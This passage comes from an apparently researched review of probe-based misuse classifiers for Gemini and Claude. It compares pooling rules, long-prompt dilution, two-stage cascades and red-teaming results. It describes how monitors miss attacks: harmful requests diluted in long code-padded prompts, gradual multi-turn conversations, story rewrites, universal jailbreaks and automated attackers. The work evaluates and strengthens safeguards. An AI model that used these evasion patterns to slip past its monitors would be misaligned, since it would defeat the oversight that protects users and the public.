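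| Automated red teaming | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one column, and even rows marked "Yes" in every column can involve a shift. For example, none of the ordinary prompts used for validation involved coding, while all of those in the test did. The training set had only 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were multi-turn attacks.

The researchers made the long test prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public software projects on related subjects. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last project. The researchers discarded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they used requests that also appeared in the training data. The published percentages match totals of 231 long attacks and 812 long harmless prompts, so one missed attack changes the miss rate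 by 0.4 percentage points.

The researchers left long prompts out of training because their activations take up too much memory. They normally compute the activations once, load them all into memory and reuse them at every training step. If Gemini's activations were as large as those of Llama-3.1-8B, with two bytes per number, the activations at one layer would take up 1.6 megabytes for a 200-token prompt and about 7 gigabytes for a 900,000-token prompt. The activations for a few hundred prompts of the longer length would not fit in the memory of the machines that train the probes.

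### Five ways to combine the readings

Suppose a prompt has n tokens, the probe's reading at token j is rⱼ, and an attention probe gives that token the positive weight aⱼ. The study compares five main pooling rules.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₙ) ÷ n |
| Moving average | the highest mⱼ, where mⱼ = 0.5rⱼ + 0.5mⱼ₋₁ and m₀ = 0 |
| Attention | (a₁r₁ + … + aₙrₙ) ÷ (a₁ + … + aₙ) |
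| Maximum | the highest rⱼ |
| Rolling window | the highest attention score over any 10 consecutive tokens |

The mean and moving-average probes are linear. The other three first pass each activation through a small neural network, then add up the results of several heads, which are copies of the formula with different learned directions. The probe the researchers selected for further experiments uses a rolling window and ten heads.

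The mean has an obvious problem with long prompts. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each have a reading of 5 and all the other tokens have a reading of −1, with the threshold at 0. In a 200-token prompt, the mean is

(100 × 5 + 100 × (−1)) ÷ 200 = 2

and the probe raises an alarm. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is

(100 × 5 + 899,900 × (−1)) ÷ 900,000 = −0.999

which is almost exactly the score of a prompt with no harmful tokens at all. The score reaches the threshold at a length of only 600 tokens, and in any longer prompt the probe misses the attack.

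With attention pooling, the problem still occurs, but only in longer prompts. If each harmful token gets 20 times the weight of an ordinary one, the score is 4.7 in the short prompt but −0.99 in the long one. For the long prompt to reach the threshold, each harmful token would need about 1,800 times the weight of an ordinary one. Training only on short prompts does not push a probe to learn such extreme weights.

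The table compares all five rules on these two prompts and on a harmless 900,000-token prompt containing one odd token with a reading of 5. It assumes the odd token gets an ordinary weight.

| Pooling rule | Attack, 200 tokens | Attack, 900,000 tokens | Harmless, one odd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 4.7 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Moving average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
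| Rolling window | 5.0 | 5.0 | −0.4 |

The last three rules catch the attack at any length, because their scores depend on the most suspicious part of the prompt. But the maximum and the moving average also raise false alarms over a single odd token. The moving average gives half of its weight to the current token, so one high reading has a large effect. The rolling window needs several high readings close together to raise an alarm, unless the odd token also gets a large weight.

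### How false alarms accumulate

One odd token may seem too rare to matter, but a long prompt provides many chances for one. If each token has an independent probability p of triggering a false alarm, the probability of at least one in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in ten million, this rate is 0.002% for a 200-token prompt, 0.1% for 10,000 tokens and 8.6% for 900,000. A threshold that looks very strict on short prompts would flag about one in twelve 900,000-token prompts. Keeping the rate at 1% for prompts of that length would require p to be about one in 90 million, which nobody could check using short prompts alone.

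Neighboring tokens share most of their context, so their readings are correlated and false alarms tend to cluster in the same prompts. The true rate should therefore rise more slowly than the formula predicts, but it should still rise. If the readings of harmless tokens follow a bell curve, the highest one is typically 2.7 standard deviations above average in a 200-token prompt and 4.8 in a 900,000-token prompt. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar effect in the attention of language models. The highest score among irrelevant passages grows with their number, so the relevant passage has to stand out more.

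Probe designers knew about dilution before the Gemini study. Researchers at Anthropic had introduced moving-average probes because dangerous content can be a tiny fraction of a long input. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) also found evidence of it in another task, detecting false statements in model-written answers. On one model, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 AUROC points when answers were capped at 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when they were capped at 1,024. Those answers were hundreds of times shorter than the Gemini prompts.

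### Results on long prompts

The table shows how often each monitor missed a long attack or flagged a harmless prompt. The monitors in the bottom three rows are language models instructed to classify the prompt.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
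| Moving average, linear | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

These results closely match the worked examples. The mean and attention probes missed nearly every attack and raised almost no false alarms, as expected if all long prompts get about the same low score. The maximum and moving-average probes caught nearly every attack, but their false-alarm rates were 13 to 26 times higher on long prompts than on short ones. The rolling-window probe missed 7 of the 231 attacks and flagged 10 of the 812 harmless prompts.

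Kramár and colleagues say they designed their maximum-based probes because attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts. In their published results, however, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 203 of the 231 attacks.

A small design change could also make false alarms much more common. A version of the maximum probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of long harmless prompts but only 1.1% of short ones, so validation on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. Each head takes its own highest reading, so more heads mean more chances for something in a long prompt to raise the score.

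Long prompts are difficult for text monitors too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three language models, missed more than half of the long attacks. The selected probe missed fewer than any of the three, but it also flagged more harmless prompts than they did, so a lower threshold may explain part of its advantage.

The choice of pooling rule hardly mattered when training and test examples came from the same sources. The researchers also trained probes on a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, for tasks such as classifying news and judging ethical statements. In these same-source tests, the median AUROCs of the attention, maximum and rolling-window probes were within about 0.01 of each other, with attention slightly ahead. A developer who ran only tests like these would have had no reason to avoid the rule that missed 88% of long attacks.

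### A single score for nine tests

To compare monitors overall, the researchers combined the nine error rates into one number:

weighted error = (50 × ordinary false alarms + 2 × security false alarms + 5 × missed attacks) ÷ 57

Ordinary false alarms are those on harmless prompts unrelated to security, and security false alarms are those on harmless prompts about security. The published scores match this formula when each term is an average over the test sets of that kind. For the selected probe, the averages are 0.97%, 9.1% and 16.5%, which gives

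(50 × 0.97 + 2 × 9.1 + 5 × 16.5) ÷ 57 = 2.6%

The large weight on ordinary prompts reflects how rarely real users ask for help with an attack. But it also means that a probe can miss many attacks and still score well. One probe with a weighted error of 2.6% missed about one attack in six. The weighted error can also stay low when a probe fails on a single kind of attack. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, but its weighted error was only 3.53%.

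The researchers used the same weights on the validation sets to choose each probe's threshold and to pick the best of 100 training runs that differed only in their random starting values. An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. The design selected with that weight flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%. The rolling window therefore works well on long prompts at both settings, but an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to accept more missed attacks.

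### Longer training prompts or a better pooling rule

The more direct remedy is to train on long prompts, which reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, with false alarms on 1.17% of long harmless prompts. The attention formula can therefore handle long prompts if the probe learns suitable weights.

Training took 22 times the resources, however, because the activations no longer fit in memory and the machines had to keep loading them in pieces. The researchers wrote a custom data-loading system that made the hardware about five times more efficient. The finished probe takes no more resources to run.

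| Approach | Relative training cost | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, short training prompts | 1 | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, long prompts added | 22 | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Rolling window, short training prompts | about 1 | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |

The two remedies differ by only about four missed attacks, so the test gives little basis for preferring either on accuracy. A company that trains one probe might accept using 22 times as much compute, since training a probe takes little compute. The increase matters more to researchers who train many. The Gemini team trained each design 100 times. It also tested about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions.

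The best design from that search performed about as well as the rolling window, missing 4.76% of long attacks and flagging 1.72% of long harmless prompts. This result is weaker evidence of transfer, because the search used error rates on long prompts to decide which designs to keep. Two of the designs it found, including the best one, used a form of maximum pooling, although the search started from an attention probe.

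The rolling-window test was also only partly blind. The probe was trained without long prompts, but its designers knew that long prompts were the problem and chose it partly for its results on the test sets. The test also covers only one kind of long prompt, in which a complete harmful request appears in one place with related code around it. A rolling window suits that arrangement because some stretch of ten tokens is likely to have high readings throughout. It might do worse when harmful intent becomes clear only from details that are far apart, unless the model's activations combine those details.

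Running the probe on a million tokens needs little extra memory. An attention probe can update its score after each token:

new average = old average + share × (new reading − old average)

where the share is the new token's weight divided by the sum of all weights so far. The monitoring program therefore stores only the average and the sum, not the earlier activations. For the rolling window, it stores the last ten readings and their weights, along with the highest score so far.

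### Attacks that are not a matter of length

The rolling window's large advantage over attention pooling did not carry over to three other kinds of attack. The last column shows the false-alarm rate on 61 harmless conversations about security, which resemble the multi-turn attacks but never become malicious.

| Monitor | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Automated red teaming missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
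|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 3.28% |
| Moving average, linear | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 75.41% |
| Maximum | 30.50% | 5.17% | 44.78% | 3.28% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 19.67% |

The multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and gradually become malicious, like those that often defeat circuit breakers. The rolling window missed fewer of them than attention did, but it flagged 7 of the 61 harmless conversations, while attention flagged 2. With so few harmless conversations, it is hard to tell whether the rolling window is better at separating them from attacks or just flags more of everything. The moving-average probe clearly flags too much, since it missed only 5% of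 the attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations. More training data might help, because the probes had only 41 multi-turn attacks to learn from.

The researchers created the known jailbreaks by applying published methods to the harmful requests in the short test set. The mean probe missed most of them, perhaps because some methods add text that dilutes the request. The attention and rolling-window probes each missed only about 2.4%, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. None of these jailbreaks was in the training data, so this is a success against new inputs, though not against adaptive attacks.

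In the automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack so that the harmful request became a natural part of a story. Rewriting can remove the harm, so another model compared the reply with a baseline reply from a version of Gemini without safety training. An attack succeeded only if the monitor missed it and the reply was at least as harmful as the baseline. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks and the attention probe missed 43.39%, a difference of four prompts out of 431. Changing the pooling rule made almost no difference here because combining readings can't produce a high score if no part of the story has a high reading.

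The choice of threshold affects these attacks even more than it affects long ones. With the earlier weighting, which produced fewer false alarms, the selected design missed 70% of the rewritten attacks and 39% of the multi-turn ones.

The study calls this test adaptive, but the final version is only partly so, because each attack is a single rewrite and the attacker does not learn from failures. The researchers had first tried giving the attacker up to ten turns with feedback on each of 100 requests. The attacker succeeded less often this way than it would have with the same number of independent first attempts. The researchers then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

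### Using two thresholds

Even on ordinary prompts, the selected probe's false-alarm rate is a problem at scale. At 0.7%, it would flag about 7,000 of every million short coding prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined it with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is between the thresholds, a language model decides.
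- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model, which costs more. To find the best pair for a given cost, the researchers start with the language model classifying every prompt. They then hand prompts over to the probe from both ends of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per call saved. Suppose the probe would add 1 error on the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts, 5 on the next 1,000, and 3 on the 1,000 highest-scoring ones. They would hand over the lowest 1,000 first, then the highest 1,000, and then the next-lowest group. Handing prompts over can also reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

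This method can adapt to traffic in which attacks are rare, because both thresholds can be set high in the score range so that the probe clears almost all ordinary prompts by itself. The rule that McKenzie and colleagues tested cannot adapt in this way, because it rechecks the scores closest to the median.

The best cascade, in which the probe sends the prompts it is uncertain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower weighted error than either Flash or the probe alone. It cost about one fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If every prompt cost the same to check, the cascade would cost about one twelfth as much as Flash at the first share and one thirty-third as much at the second. The figure of one fiftieth therefore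 requires that the prompts sent to Flash were cheaper than average or that their share was smaller than either reported figure.

The gain in accuracy is less certain than the savings. The confidence intervals of most options overlap, and the researchers used test results to pick the best points on the cost curve. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results as the second stage than Flash did at every cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model also increased the error.

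A cascade can correct the probe's mistakes only when their scores fall between the thresholds. In the dilution example, a mean probe gave the long attack a score of −0.999 and would give an entirely harmless prompt −1. No practical pair of thresholds would send the attack to the language model without sending nearly all the harmless prompts too, so a cascade still needs a probe that pools well. An attack disguised well enough to get a very low score would also bypass the language model, even if that model could have recognized it. The language model can also miss disguised attacks that the probe sends to it. Flash by itself missed 21% of the rewritten attacks.

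### The probes in use

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google deployed against cyber misuse, but do not say that the deployed version is the rolling-window probe from their tests. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, an update from Google DeepMind's safety team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say that adding probes to Gemini was complex because it affected many parts of the infrastructure. They also say that the company started work on such safeguards well before they were needed because of its safety framework. They give no detection or false-alarm rates for the probes in use.

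A later Google safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), evaluates the coverage of misuse safeguards separately from their robustness to jailbreaks. Both sets of evaluations include cybersecurity.

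## Probes in Anthropic's deployed jailbreak classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published more than Google, which has not reported how well its deployed probes withstand deliberate attacks. Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons include a linear probe that reads every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Paid testers attacked the whole system for about 1,700 hours and found one serious way past it. It is less clear how much of that protection comes from the probe.

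### Reusing the model's own activations

Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's earlier safeguard, screens prompts and replies with separate language models. Another model writes their training examples from a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the computation required. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the guarded model's own activations could be used for the same screening with less computation.

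They tested linear probes and a retrained final layer. The retrained layer is a modified copy of the model's last layer that classifies the prompt, while the original layer still generates the reply. For comparison, they also trained separate classifiers of several sizes. They trained all of these on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons.

The test used about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 were dangerous questions altered in various ways, some of which did not appear in training. The rest came from people who had attacked other classifiers. The researchers scored each method by its detection rates at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. The costs in the table are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential.

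| Method | Cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean over all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after a question about harm | 3% | Similar to the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

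On synthetic prompts like those in training, the retrained layer's errors were as large as those of much smaller separate classifiers, but it did far better than they did on new attacks. The researchers think it generalized better because it was built on a larger model. By contrast, many of the harm probes in other studies had excellent results on familiar data but poor ones on new datasets.

A method that needs little compute could also screen prompts for the largest classifier. Using the moving-average probe or the retrained layer this way reduced compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance.

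Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that nobody had attacked these methods directly. The human attackers had targeted other models and did not know about the probes. A probe might do worse under direct attack because it depends on the same model that the attacker is manipulating.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first describes weaknesses in the older system, which checked prompts and replies separately. Some attacks got through because neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. Such attacks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Under two of them, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% and 32%. The loss varied, so the researchers expect attackers to find versions that weaken the model less.

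Their solution is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. This should help with unfamiliar inputs, because even if an attacker words a request unlike anything in the training data, a useful reply still has to convey the harmful information in a form the attacker can understand. If understanding the reply requires the earlier conversation, the classifier has access to that too.

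A probe can work the same way with almost no extra compute, because the model's activations during the reply also reflect the prompt. Like the probes that Zou and colleagues tested, it can stop a reply partway through.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

The training data has one label for each whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout that shared opening.

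Cunningham, Wei and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, for the same reason that the rolling window for Gemini covers ten. They then give each position in the exchange a weight that depends on its averaged score:

weight = exp(averaged score) ÷ sum of exp(averaged score) over all positions

loss = sum over positions of (weight × prediction error)

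The prediction error is the standard one for logistic regression. If an exchange has only three positions, with averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4 (positive scores indicate harm), the last position gets 99.7% of the weight. The table compares the resulting loss with the loss from weighting all three positions equally.

| True label of the exchange | Equal weights | Weights based on scores |
|---|---|---|
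| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has done what the developer wants by scoring the harmless opening low and giving a high score once harm appears. Equal weights would still penalize it heavily for the low scores on the opening, but the new weights hardly penalize it. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm that would have cut off a legitimate reply, and the new weights penalize it much more than equal weights would.

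The probe reads activations from every layer at once. In use, it replaces the 16-token average with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Training required only about a quarter of the data available for the separate classifiers, and more data did not improve the probe.

### The probe on a fixed set of attacks

The best evidence about the probe itself comes from about 7,000 existing exchanges in which human testers tried to obtain weapons information. None of these testers had contributed training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat.

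With activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It beat a separate classifier built on a small internal model and nearly matched one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large as the internal model. The probe did worse with fewer layers, or without either the averaging or the score-based weights, and worst without both.

The probe was not weak on its own by this measure, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. As with circuit breakers, a low refusal rate on general conversations can hide such false positives. If 0.5% of requests concerned biology research and a classifier refused a tenth of those and nothing else, its overall refusal rate would be only 0.05%.

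Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers, which takes more compute. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with Haiku's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so the probe and Haiku could more often catch what the other missed. The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair using the test data, which favors the combinations, but an equal mixture of the probe and Haiku was already close to the best.

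These results show that the probe transfers to attacks by new people. They don't cover adaptive attacks. They also provide little evidence about very long prompts, because the researchers cut the test data to at most 20,000 tokens of context.

### What the second stage adds

In the system built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads every exchange. When its score passes a fairly low threshold, a classifier built on Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

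final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means recording a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A probe that refused everything above the same threshold would have blocked about 110 times as many exchanges. Because the second stage reviews what the probe escalates, the probe can use a much lower threshold than it could alone, and attackers have a harder time staying below it.

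If an attack fools the Haiku classifier, a high probe score can still get it blocked. But an attack that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the second stage, as in the Gemini cascade.

The probe's effect on compute is easier to isolate. In an earlier cascade, a small language model did the first check and used about 77% of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe removes nearly all of that. The probe also escalated 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, which would reduce the remaining 23% to about 13% of the original total. Together, these changes would reduce compute eightfold, which matches the reduction the researchers report. Anthropic puts the total added compute at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers.

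### Live red teaming

Anthropic also paid people to break the complete system, with rewards of up to $35,000. Testers had to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. An answer counted if language-model graders gave it at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it succeeded on more than five questions.

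The table compares four systems. Costs are relative to the oldest one.

| System | Test queries | High-risk attacks | Attacks per 100,000 queries | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28% | 0.036% |
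| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to develop, and no attack obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Four attacks had obtained such answers from the oldest system, and one had from the system with the single exchange classifier.

Finding only one high-risk attack does not show that the probe made the system safer. If the system with the probe were as vulnerable as the cascade before it, testers would have found at most one such attack about 48% of the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, the chance would be about 12%. These estimates treat queries as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

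Other things also changed between the tests. The four systems guarded three different Claude models. For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with grading criteria. The live tests never compared the same system with and without its probe.

Paid testers also aren't the strongest possible attackers. They found no attack that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two exchange classifiers, but expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. The paper reports no comparable expert test of the version with the probe.

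Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can control a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The live tests did not compare the two directly, and attackers in other studies have fooled probes with inputs optimized to do so. There is better evidence that the probe makes different mistakes from the Haiku classifier.

### Newer results

Since then, Anthropic has extended its classifiers to cybersecurity. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Opus 5 use the same two stages, in which a probe checks all traffic and a language model checks the conversations the probe flags. The later results are for complete safeguards and don't include the performance of the probes themselves.

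Refusal rates depend heavily on which requests Anthropic chooses to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company blocked almost all biology requests to the more capable Claude Fable 5 at release and sent them to a weaker model. In August, it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Professional biology research still triggers the safeguards. The 0.05% refusal rate from 2025 therefore applies to one model and one set of rules, and other probe-based systems may refuse far more.

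Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers attacks on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. One outside company spent about 74 hours on the model and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted use and that six produced no working exploit. The other four produced working exploits, but only with a second, less capable model supplying critical steps. Another company sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a working attack.

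Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but this does not rule out less severe ones. Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's own draft scale, which considers how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use.

A classifier also offers no protection when it isn't running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover one stream of contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had already found during testing that software bugs could act as effective jailbreaks.

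The most serious challenge to the human red-teaming results came from an October 2026 update to Anthropic's safety roadmap. The company had built an automated attacker and compared it with the people in its reward program, using eight questions and three generations of its deployed biological-weapons classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human programs had run for weeks or months.

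If few human testers succeed, that may therefore be due as much to the testers' limits as to the classifiers' strength. The update does not report how severe the automated attacks were or which stage failed, so it is unclear whether a better second-stage classifier would stop them.
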